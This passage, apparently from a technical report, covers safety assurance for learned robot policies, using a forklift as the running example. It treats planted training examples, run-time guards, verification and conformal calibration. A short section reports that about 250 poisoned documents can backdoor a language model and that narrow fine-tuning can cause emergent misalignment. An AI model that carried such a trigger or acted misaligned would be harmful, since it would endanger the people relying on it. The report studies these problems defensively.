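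With all the training data, the system with rules was about six percentage points less accurate than the neural system. With 5% of the data, the gap grew to 11 points (30% against 41%). Richards and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the rules, and other differences in training may have contributed. On three-digit sums, where the rule was exactly right, 5% of the data gave 92% accuracy with the rule and 18% without it. A good rule therefore helped much more when data was scarce, though the scarcity may also have increased the harm done by a poor one.

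A false rule misleads a learner more when data are scarce. Suppose an engineer tells the learner that pallets wrapped in film always have stable loads, when in fact one wrapped pallet in five is unstable. The learner gives this rule the same weight as 50 observations of stable wrapped pallets. After seeing 50 real ones, ten of them unstable, it estimates the risk as 10/100, or 10%, half the true figure. Without the rule, 50 pallets would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of the true figure. After 5,000 real pallets, 1,000 of them unstable, the estimate with the rule is 1,000/5,050, or 19.8%.

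The learner treats this rule as evidence, so data can correct it, just as data can correct a misjudged numerical prior. But a reasoning layer that enforces "wrapped means stable" will still make the same mistake after 5,000 examples. If the labels contradict the enforced rule, the network may learn to output a false symbol, reporting that unstable wrapped pallets have no film, because that satisfies both the rule and the labels.

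Even a rule that engineers add to prevent shortcuts can be wrong. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving a driving system the rule that red and green lights never appear together, so that it cannot freely confuse people with red lights. This rule works for a single traffic light, but at a junction a camera image may show a red light for one lane and a green light for another.

Engineers can test a rule on cases that it applies to and that weren't used to write it. If 20% of wrapped pallets are unstable, inspecting 14 wrapped pallets gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exception. If only 1% are unstable, the same chance requires inspecting 299. When only one pallet in ten has film, the crew would have to go through about 3,000 pallets to find 299 wrapped ones. Engineers can also train the system with and without the rule and compare the results on held-out cases, although a small test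 set will reveal only large differences.

Experts can often find the limits of a rule faster than you would by testing it on random cases. It helps to ask someone who did not write the rule to describe situations where following it would be dangerous, such as when a wrapped load has got wet. This also helps to identify missing rules, which no test of the existing rules will reveal. When a held-out case contradicts a rule, an expert has to decide whether the rule, the label or the reading of the image is wrong.

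Explicit symbols make that decision easier. Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, tested systems that recognise aircraft from their attributes. The system with rules was less accurate than an ordinary network, at 89.7% against 92.1% on one set of images and 91.1% against 92.5% on another, but engineers could trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network had misread. If all the attributes are right and the answer is still wrong, the rule is probably wrong. Ly and colleagues also built software that turns descriptions in ordinary language into rules linking attributes to aircraft types. This saves work, but an error in a description could become a false rule, so experts still need to check the output.

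### Corrupted and planted examples

Examples can be wrong by accident, as when a driver presses the wrong button, or because someone plants them to change the system's behaviour. Either way, the harm depends partly on how many good examples there are. A classifier that uses prototypes averages its n examples of each class:

c = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for example i. Replacing one good example out of n with a bad one a distance D away moves the average by D/n, which is a fifth of D with five examples and a five-hundredth of D with 500.

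Suppose a single number describes each pallet. Five sound pallets have the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0, and damaged pallets average 10. The classifier labels a pallet sound if its value is below 5, the midpoint between the two averages. Someone replaces the fifth example with a planted one with the value 50, labelled "sound". The average for sound pallets rises to 9.8 and the midpoint to 9.9, so the classifier accepts nearly half of the damaged pallets. With 500 sound examples, the same replacement would move the midpoint by only about 0.05.

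The remedies for shortcuts can make a system more vulnerable to wrong labels. A system with one labelled image per symbol learns the symbol's meaning entirely from that image. If the label is wrong, every altered copy made from the image has the wrong label too.

A robust average limits the influence of extreme examples. The median of the five values, including the planted one, is still 0, and it tolerates up to two bad examples out of five. A trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, is also 0. For images, which are represented by many numbers, a similar option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples.

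This protection has drawbacks. With five sound examples from a normal distribution, the median has about 1.4 times the variance of the ordinary average. More seriously, an unusual example may be genuine. If only one of the forklift's demonstrations shows a pallet in reflective film at night, a method that discards outliers might remove the only example of how to handle that situation. A robust average also does little against a planted example that looks ordinary.

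To check provenance, the team records who made each demonstration, when, and with which truck and software, and stores a cryptographic fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file. These records can show that a file came from the approved driver, but not that the driver did the task safely. Someone still has to watch the demonstrations, which is easier when there are few of them. The 58 real demonstrations for Oishi and Ito's model forklift lasted about 48 minutes, so a second expert could review all of them in a morning.

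Engineers can use leave-one-out tests to look for examples with unusual influence. They remove one example, retrain the system, compare its behaviour, and repeat this for every example. In the pallet classifier, removing the planted example moves the average by about 10, while removing any other moves it by less than 3. Duggan and colleagues' neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes to train, so testing 50 demonstrations this way would take about 28 hours. For a VLA that trains for 40 hours, the same test would take about 83 days on one machine.

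An influential example may be a good one, so an expert has to look at it. Testing the effect of removing one example at a time can also miss planted examples that come in pairs, since the other stays in place. Neural networks vary between training runs on the same data, so engineers need several runs to tell this variation from the effect of a missing example.

Richards and colleagues also describe an attacker who tampers with the training data to plant a hidden trigger, but they report results only for altered inputs. Their results therefore don't show whether rules protect a neurosymbolic system against tampered training data.

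Large models can be vulnerable to bad examples even when these are a tiny share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could install a hidden trigger in a language model. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew, so adding clean data did not dilute the attack. Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples of one narrow fault, such as insecure code, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and described it in *Nature* in 2026.

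These findings concern language models, and the numbers may be quite different for a VLA that drives a forklift. But they suggest testing a fine-tuned VLA on more than the task in its demonstrations, because demonstrations of placing pallets could also change how the forklift moves near people.

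## Limiting what the learned part can do, in training and in use

Checking the examples will not find every fault, so engineers also limit the harm a faulty policy can do. During training, they control which situations the machine tries and keep a person ready to take over. In use, they add a run-time guard that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. These limits also depend on prior knowledge, such as how hard the truck can brake, and someone has to show that this knowledge is correct.

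### Expert intervention during practice

Because demonstrations seldom show recovery from mistakes, small errors can add up. Suppose a move takes 100 steps, and at each step the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that puts it in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. It averages 0.1 wrong steps per move if it recovers at once, but about five if it keeps making mistakes until the end of the move.

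In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The developers add these answers to the training data and train the policy again. The new examples come from situations the policy itself reaches, including by mistake.

Letting an unfinished policy drive a forklift is dangerous, so in later versions of the method the expert watches and takes the controls when something looks wrong. The expert's recovery becomes a new demonstration. The policy can learn more from this than from another clean run, because the recovery covers a situation the policy handled badly.

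But the expert needs time to react. If noticing the problem and pressing the brake takes one second, a truck at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before it starts to slow down and another metre while stopping. At 0.5 metres per second, the total is about 0.56 metres. Practice should therefore begin at low speed, with foam dummies in place of people. An expert who has just watched fifty good moves may also react slowly if the next one is bad.

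### Choosing the next demonstration

Developers can also save examples by asking the expert for the demonstrations that the policy needs most. To find them, they can use an ensemble, as they can for ambiguous symbols, and measure how much several copies of the policy disagree in each candidate situation:

u(s) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖πₖ(s) − π̄(s)‖²

Here K is the number of copies, πₖ(s) is the action that copy k would take in situation s, and π̄(s) is the average of their actions. If the copies agree about bare pallets in daylight but steer differently towards a film-wrapped pallet at night, the driver should demonstrate the second case. As before, this fails if all the copies share a mistake.

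A Gaussian process gives the uncertainty directly. In the earlier stopping-distance example, one measurement at 1,000 kg left about 63% of the original variance at 1,500 kg but only 1% at 1,050 kg, so a second measurement at 1,050 kg would add almost nothing.

Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the forklift should refuse any load that leans by more than some limit between 0 and 12.8 degrees, and an expert labels photographs of loads "accept" or "refuse". If each photograph shows a load leaning at the middle of the remaining range, seven labels locate the limit to within 0.1 degrees. With photographs chosen at random, and all angles equally common, it would take about 380 labels to be 95% confident of the same precision.

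The seven labels are enough only if there is a single sharp limit and every label is right. One wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later questions cannot correct it. The seven photographs are also a poor guide to how often the finished rule errs, because most show loads close to the limit. To support an error rate of at most 1 in 100, a fair test still needs 299 photographs drawn at random from normal use, with no errors on any of them.

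This kind of search works for photographs because asking about a bad load harms nobody. A truck that tested speeds the same way would start in the middle of the range and might crash on its first attempt.

### SafeOpt's growing safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for good settings while trying only those it can infer to be safe. It starts from at least one setting that engineers already know is safe. After each trial, it uses the result to infer which other settings are safe and adds them to those it can try.

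Suppose engineers want to find out how fast the forklift can approach a person. They set up a foam dummy, have the truck brake at a fixed distance from it, and measure the stopping margin, which is the gap left when the truck has stopped. A new speed v′ joins the safe set if some speed v already in the set satisfies

ℓ(v) − L·|v − v′| ≥ r

Here ℓ(v) is a lower bound on the margin at speed v, L is the most the margin can change per unit of speed, and r is the required margin.

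At 0.5 metres per second, the margin is at least 0.8 metres, which is 0.6 metres more than the required 0.2. If the margin changes by at most 2 metres for each metre per second of speed, the truck can go up to 0.6/2 = 0.3 metres per second faster and still keep the required margin, so speeds up to 0.8 metres per second may be tried next. If a trial at 0.8 shows a margin of at least 0.5 metres, the limit rises to 0.95 metres per second.

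The lower bound comes from a Gaussian process fitted to the trials so far:

ℓ(v) = μ(v) − β·σ(v)

where μ is the predicted margin, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how cautious the bound is. If the prediction at 0.5 metres per second is 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, β = 2 gives the 0.8 metres used above. With β = 4 the bound would be 0.6 metres, and the truck could try only speeds up to 0.7.

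SafeOpt chooses between settings that might be the best and settings whose trial might enlarge the safe set. It tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, which may not be the fastest safe speed. The original version maximises the same quantity that it has to keep above the threshold. The forklift's owners want more speed, not a larger safety margin, so they need one of the later versions, which treat safety separately.

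### What SafeOpt has to assume

The safety guarantee holds only if β is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretically justified value with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they ran SafeOpt on a computer-generated function 10,000 times for each way of setting β.

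| How the experiment set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Calculated from theory, with the true norm | 0 |
| Calculated from theory, with a norm that was too small | 1,338 |

The norm in the table measures how large and irregular a function is. Calculating β requires an upper limit on this norm, and the calculated values should have kept unsafe runs to about 1%. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a limit from what engineers normally know about a machine. Using a very high guess instead makes the uncertainty so wide that the safe set may stop growing.

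Their alternative, LoSBO, keeps the bound on change, L, but drops the Gaussian process from the safety rule. The rule now subtracts the largest possible measurement error from the measured margin. If the reading at 0.5 metres per second is 0.9 metres and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres, the true margin is at least 0.8 metres, and speeds up to 0.8 metres per second are again safe. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe speed to try, but a poor model can now only slow the search. The guarantee also no longer depends on probability. If L and the error limit are right, the algorithm never makes an unsafe trial.

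Whether the allowed speed is safe then depends on the engineers' estimate of L. If they guess 1 when the true value is 2, they will allow 1.1 metres per second. The margin at that speed could be −0.4 metres, which means the truck would need another 40 cm to stop after reaching the dummy. They cannot safely estimate L by trying different speeds, because they would need to know those speeds were safe before trying them.

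Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply that L can come from physics or from a detailed simulation, and that engineers have to judge it case by case. For the forklift, the physics is simple. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the truck at *a* metres per second squared, each extra metre per second at speed *v* reduces the margin by about 0.3 + *v*/*a* metres. On a dry floor, where *a* is 2, the bound of 2 holds up to 3.4 metres per second. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it holds only up to 1.7 metres per second.

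The experiments on LoSBO favoured it because they used artificial functions, so the team could calculate the steepest slope and add 10%, which nobody can do with a real truck. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best safe setting, although it explored well in these tests.

The rules of thumb have worked on real machines. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2016) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, starting from a safe setting that performed poorly. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this version fixed β at 2 and used no bound on change. They accept that such shortcuts can work, but argue that you can't find a good β by trial and error when even one crash is unacceptable. Breaking a quadrotor is tolerable in a tuning experiment, so this success is much weaker evidence that the shortcuts are suitable for a forklift that works near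 people.

### Shields

After training, a run-time guard sits between the policy and the motors. One type, the shield, uses a simplified model of the task to compute in advance which actions are safe in each situation.

To build a shield, a program first marks every situation that counts as a failure. It then marks any situation in which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The truck may take an action only if that action cannot lead to a marked situation.

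Suppose the model divides time into half-seconds and allows the truck speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. The truck can change speed by one level per half-second, and during that half-second it covers the distance for the higher of the two speeds. A person in front may walk towards it at up to 1 metre per second. Working backwards from contact with a moving truck gives the following limits.

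| Truck's speed | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m |

Suppose the truck is moving at 2 metres per second, 4.5 metres from a person, and the policy selects a speed of 3 metres per second. After half a second the gap could be 2.5 metres, which is too small for the selected speed, so the shield blocks the change. If the truck stays at 2 metres per second, the gap will be at least 3 metres, which is enough. In the next half-second, the shield will make the truck slow down.

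*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two places to put a shield. It can come after the policy, where it checks each action and makes the smallest change needed to make it safe, or before the policy, where it removes unsafe actions from the policy's list of choices. A VLA produces continuous movements and has no such list, so a shield after it is easier to build. The shield must check each movement as the truck carries it out, because a person may step into the aisle while the truck is still following an older plan.

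Engineers can also give the policy a signal when the shield has changed its action, which matters if the policy continues to learn. Without that signal, it may learn that its dangerous proposals turn out well, and it will then behave badly if anyone switches the shield off or moves the policy to another truck.

The engineers have to know how the truck moves and how people might move. The assumption in the example fails if someone runs at the truck. The model of these movements must also stay small. One person in a straight aisle is easy to model, but five people who can each stand in any of 1,000 floor squares give 10¹⁵ arrangements. Engineers simplify such models by rounding in the safe direction, which reduces performance. At 2 metres per second, the shield requires a gap of 2.5 metres, while exact physics would require 2 metres.

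### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job without dividing the world into steps. Engineers write a function b of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The guard then allows only actions for which

db/dt ≥ −κb

where κ is a positive constant. The closer b gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

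For a forklift approaching a stationary person, a suitable function is

b = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the person in metres, 0.5 is the gap to keep, and the last term is the distance the truck needs to stop. If u is the truck's acceleration, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(κb/v − 1)

If a = 2, κ = 1 and the truck is moving at 2 metres per second, then b is 2.5 when the person is 4 metres away, and the truck may accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 2.5 metres, b is 1 and the truck has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder. At 1.5 metres, b is zero and the truck has to brake fully. When the policy outputs an acceleration above the limit, the guard lowers it to the limit, which is the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

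The engineers need to know the machine's dynamics and find a function for which a permitted action always exists. This is easy for braking in a straight line but can be very hard for a machine with many joints. A wrong value for something like the braking deceleration is also dangerous. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead of a truck moving at 2 metres per second, full braking on a dry floor leaves the intended half-metre gap. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the truck hits the person at 1 metre per second.

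The engineers can design for the wet floor by setting a = 1. The truck then has to brake gently when the person is still 4 metres away, a distance at which the earlier version let it accelerate. It also has to do this on dry days.

### Switching to a simple controller

A third option, the Simplex architecture, keeps a simple, well-understood controller in reserve. The learned policy controls the machine as long as the simple controller could still bring it to safety. A monitor switches to the simple controller just before that stops being possible.

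The simple controller for a forklift might brake in a straight line until the truck stops. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.6 metres before it starts to slow and another 1 metre while braking. A person walking towards it covers 1.3 metres in the same time. The monitor therefore has to hand over control to this controller by the time the person is 2.9 metres away, or 4.9 metres if the engineers allow for a wet floor.

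This approach requires less knowledge than a full model of the task, because the engineers only have to know where the simple controller works and don't need to understand the policy. But the truck loses the policy's skill at each handover, so it stops for someone it could easily have steered around, and in a busy warehouse it may hardly move.

The approach also assumes there is a safe state to return to. A stationary forklift is usually safe, but it can block a fire exit, and hard braking can throw a raised load forward. Stopping was itself a problem for the Waymo cars stranded by San Francisco's power cut. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its reserve controller has to be able to fly it.

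Like the rules in NEUPRO, none of these guards can protect a person whom the sensors have missed.

### When the policy and the guard fail together

A guard can make a strict target look much easier to reach. If the policy would cause contact in 1 move in 100, and the guard misses 1 in 100 of those errors, contact occurs in 1 move in 10,000. That rate is the forklift's contact target, and testing it directly would take 29,956 failure-free moves.

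Testing the parts separately seems to need far fewer trials. The developers run the policy 299 times with foam dummies and no guard, and see no contact. They also give the guard 299 policy errors, and it catches them all. Each test supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on that part's failure rate, with 95% confidence. Because each test has a 5% chance of a mistake, the developers can have at least 90% confidence in both limits together after 598 trials.

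This works only if the guard is tested on errors that the policy makes. The first test produced none. If the policy errs once in 100 moves, collecting 299 errors takes about 29,900 moves, almost as many as the direct test. Collecting them would take even more moves with a better policy.

Developers can collect errors in fewer trials by using simulation, expert interventions during practice, or staged difficult scenes. But a simulator may produce different errors from the real truck, interventions come from earlier versions of the policy, and staged scenes reflect what the engineers thought would be difficult. These methods therefore save trials only to the extent that developers have good reason to think the errors resemble the real ones.

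Testing the guard on ordinary scenes, such as people walking down a well-lit aisle, can be badly misleading because the policy and the guard tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose 5% of moves take place in poor light, and the policy errs in 20% of these and never in good light. The guard also misses people in 20% of the poorly lit moves and in none of the others. Averaged over all moves, each part fails once in 100. But both fail in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002 of moves, or 1 in 500, which is 20 times the target.

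Testing the guard on 299 of the policy's actual errors would reveal this, because the guard would miss about 60 of them. The program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment also failed on some of the same inputs.

The policy and the guard may fail together because some scenes are hard for both, such as one where a person is crouching behind a pallet. They may also share a camera that sunlight can blind, a pre-trained model whose training data included few people in rain capes, or a design team that never thought of ladders. A guard that uses a laser scanner avoids sharing the camera and the model, but it may still fail along with the policy, since neither a camera nor a laser can detect someone fully hidden behind a rack.

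Engineers can reduce the dependence further by giving the guard a much easier task than the policy has. A guard that stops for anything in the path does not need to distinguish a person from a cardboard box. It will stop unnecessarily more often, but an unusual image is less likely to make it fail.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks them one at a time. A verification program takes a trained network, a defined set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input for which the condition fails, or runs out of time without an answer.

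Many of these networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose a tiny network calculates y = x − ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. The output of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so bounding the two terms separately shows only that y lies between −2 and 1. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative, the ReLU gives 0 and y equals x, which is below zero. If x is zero or positive, the ReLU gives x and y is zero. Both cases satisfy the condition, which completes the proof.

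Splitting n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Practical programs calculate better bounds to need fewer splits, and the best ones now do this on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programs on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Problems settled by the best program |
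|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | All 186 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | All 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft. Three programs settled every problem within the limit of about two minutes per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so verification can find faults as well as prove their absence.

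The other two rows show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Vision transformers, a type of network related to those in VLAs, use calculations more complicated than ReLUs. The team behind the winning program had proposed this test, removed its easiest problems and made the transformers much smaller than normal. At a session in January 2026, VNN-COMP gave VLAs as one reason for verification, but π0 has about 24 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2025 competition.

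Verification programs can also be wrong. In one set of 50 problems, each had a hidden counterexample, so no correct proof was possible. Two programs still reported proofs, one for 12 of the problems and the other for 18. The overall winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed these problems too. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and a false proof is discovered only if another program finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues hope that programs will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

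Even a correct proof covers only what the engineers managed to specify. They can define "distance below 2 metres and speed above 1 metre per second" exactly, but not "there is a person in this image", because nobody can list the combinations of pixel values that show a person in every pose, in all clothing and in any light. They use a learned detector because they cannot write that definition.

Researchers therefore prove only that a network's answer for one human-labelled photograph stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small limit. For the vision transformers, that limit was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A stable answer can still be wrong, and these networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

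Another set of problems in the competition covered camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A forklift at 2 metres per second moves that far in five microseconds. A proof of this kind shows that the network is not extremely fragile around one photograph, but it gives almost no evidence of how the network will respond to the next person who walks into the aisle.

A proof can cover more images if a second network generates them. In one benchmark, a generator produced images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. Engineers could then try to prove that the estimated distance was close to the chosen one across a range of distances. Such a proof applies to every image the generator can produce within that range, but someone still has to show that the images the camera captures will be similar.

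Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that careful design can make ordinary software extremely reliable because the software has a specification. They think learned models, whose failures are easy to find, are unlikely to reach that reliability, and propose statistical guarantees instead. Such guarantees would again require the large numbers of trials that a proof was supposed to avoid.

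Verification is more useful for a small network inside a guard. Suppose a network sets the forklift's braking from the distance to the nearest obstacle, speed, load, slope and fork height. With five inputs, the network could be about the size of the collision-avoidance networks, and engineers could prove that it brakes fully whenever the distance is too short for the speed.

Such a proof would still cover only the network. In their 2026 competition report, Sasaki and colleagues distinguish proofs of this kind from proofs about a whole system, in which the network's output changes the machine's motion and the motion changes the next input. Proving that the truck stops in time also requires a model of its brakes, its tyres and the floor.

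The 2025 competition included 12 problems of this type. Small networks served as safety certificates, which work much like barrier functions, for machines described by two to six numbers. The best program settled all 12 and found half of the certificates faulty. A developer who learns a barrier function from data could therefore check it over every state in the model.

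## Deciding when the system should not act

A run-time guard blocks dangerous movements, but it does not stop a truck from safely carrying a pallet to the wrong place. Engineers can reduce such errors by having the truck abstain and call an operator when it is likely to be wrong. This works only if the truck's confidence is lower on the moves that would fail.

### What a call costs

Suppose the forklift misplaces 3% of its pallets when it works alone. Each misplaced pallet takes up an hour of someone's time. Each call to an operator takes five minutes and always prevents the error. If the forklift makes 20 moves a day and never calls, misplaced pallets take up 36 minutes a day on average.

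Suppose the truck calls on the 10% of moves where it is least confident, and those moves include two-thirds of its errors. The remaining errors waste 12 minutes a day and the calls take 10, for a total of 22. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the same number of calls would prevent only 10% of the errors, and the total would be about 42 minutes, which is worse than never calling.

For a single move, a call is worthwhile if

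p > c / L

where p is the probability that the move will fail, c is the cost of a call and L is the cost of a failure. Here the limit is 5/60, or about 8%, so the truck should call whenever its confidence is below 92%. But if the truck succeeds only 85% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, it will go ahead with moves that are nearly twice as risky as the limit allows. Needless calls also have a hidden cost, because an operator who gets many of them may start approving moves without looking.

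### Why networks trained on little data are overconfident

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total.

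A classifier calculates a number for each possible answer and converts the numbers into probabilities. If two answers have the numbers 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. Doubling the numbers to 4 and 0 raises it to 98% without changing which answer comes first. When that answer is right, doubling also lowers the training loss, so once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training keeps raising its confidence. A large network can easily reach that point with thirty examples and still be wrong about many new ones.

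*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) proves that even simple linear classifiers can differ in accuracy while both become arbitrarily confident. In its example, one classifier learns from 30 times as many examples as the other, and the one with fewer examples is less accurate.

Experiments on neural networks show the same pattern. In *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020), networks trained on parts of a large image collection became increasingly overconfident while their error rate on new images stayed level. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) followed a network through training. Early on, its expected calibration error (ECE) on new images was below 5%, although it misclassified more than 20% of them. By the end, its ECE was close to its error rate, so it was almost fully confident even when it was wrong. Xie, Tang and colleagues find in *Do Not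 Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) that later training or fine-tuning often adds little accuracy but a lot of calibration error.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of data set, model and score. Calibration got worse in 112 of them, and the change was statistically significant in 43. The risk seems greater for things the few examples leave out. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that CLIP, a pre-trained model that matches images with text, had an ECE of 4.4% on classes absent from the tuning examples before tuning and 12.6% after tuning with a method called CoOp.

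More training examples usually improve calibration, but engineers cannot rely on this. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), each increase in examples per class improved both accuracy and calibration. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the expected calibration error was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth, but the model was still overconfident when trained on the full dataset. The differences between dataset sizes were about as large as the variation between training runs, so engineers can infer little about a particular network's calibration from the size of its training set.

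Engineers can correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's numbers by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. In the example above, T = 2 would lower 98% back to 88%. Engineers choose T using held-out examples, and only 14 were available at the smallest size in the 2026 experiment. A single constant also cannot correct a truck whose confidence is too high at night and too low by day.

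### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the network's confidence being accurate. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers, large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose an operator tells the truck to put a pallet by the blue racks, and the network gives a probability to each marked place it can see. For a 90% target, the split version works as follows:

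1. Engineers hold out a calibration set of n examples with known answers, which the network never trains on.
2. They give each example a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right place.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted error rate, here 0.1.
4. For each new instruction, the truck keeps every place that would have a score no higher than the threshold.

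With 20 calibration examples, k is 19. If the 19th smallest score is 0.7, the truck keeps every place with a probability of at least 30%. When the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, only one place remains and the truck goes there. When they are 55%, 35% and 10%, two places remain and the truck asks the operator to choose. It also calls the operator if no place qualifies. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) reports that a system called KnowNo uses conformal prediction in a similar way to decide when a robot's planner should ask for help.

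The rule works because of how the scores rank. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions among the 20 old scores and itself. It therefore falls within the threshold with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th score, which is exactly 90% of 20, would give only 18/21, or 85.7%. In general, if no two scores are equal,

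1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This guarantee holds however poor the network is, although a poor network will produce large sets and many calls. The probability is an average over new examples and over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. For the one calibration set they have, coverage (the share of new cases whose set contains the right answer) may be below 90%.

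Even if coverage is guaranteed to be 90%, the truck can also be wrong in more than 10% of the moves it makes alone. Suppose the set contains a single place for half of all instructions, and the sets for the other half always contain the right place. The 10% of instructions whose sets miss the right place are then all in the first half, so the truck goes to the wrong place in 20% of the moves it makes alone.

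### What small calibration sets do

With a 99% target, the system needs at least 99 calibration examples before it can exclude any place. With 98, k is 99 and there is no 99th score to use as a threshold, so the truck has to keep every place and call the operator every time.

With fewer examples, engineers can use a lower target, but the coverage they get depends heavily on which examples they happen to draw. When the scores are continuous, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 20 examples and a 90% target, this is Beta(19, 2). Its mean is 90.5%, but coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.39 and below 80% with probability 0.07.

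A stricter approach is to choose the threshold so that coverage reaches a target level with a stated confidence. If engineers set the threshold at the largest of n scores, coverage falls below 90% only if all n scores come from the lowest 90% of the distribution. This has probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.047 for n = 29. So 29 examples are enough for 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
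|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest score | 90.9% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | Second largest | 90.5% | 39% | 7% |
| 29 | Largest | 96.7% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 46 | Second largest | 95.7% | 5% | 0.04% |

The last two rows meet the stricter guarantee. Using the largest of 29 scores is fragile, because one mislabelled example with a score of 0.99 would make the truck keep every place with a probability of at least 1%. With 46 examples, engineers can use the second largest score and tolerate one such mistake.

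The calculation is the same as for failure-free trials, so 99% coverage with 95% confidence requires 299 calibration examples. A better pre-trained model would produce smaller prediction sets and fewer calls, but would not reduce the number of examples required.

An earlier paper, *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), applies this kind of guarantee to hospital alarms. It treats an alarm as false only if "false" is the only answer in the confidence set, so an uncertain case still counts as a possible real alarm.

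### Two papers on calibrating once

In December 2025, two papers examined the difference between average coverage and the coverage of a single calibrated system. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) considered fast models that stand in for slow engineering simulations, for example in aircraft design. They drew artificial prediction errors from a normal distribution, calibrated on them, and repeated this 10,000 times. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 46% of the calibrated systems had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below 86%.

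They propose that engineers specify a minimum coverage and a confidence, then use the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank that satisfies both. For 100 examples, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this means using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. In their artificial example, the resulting intervals are about a fifth wider on average. (One equation in the paper appears to use the confidence where it needs the permitted chance of falling short, so anyone writing their own program should check it against the definition.)

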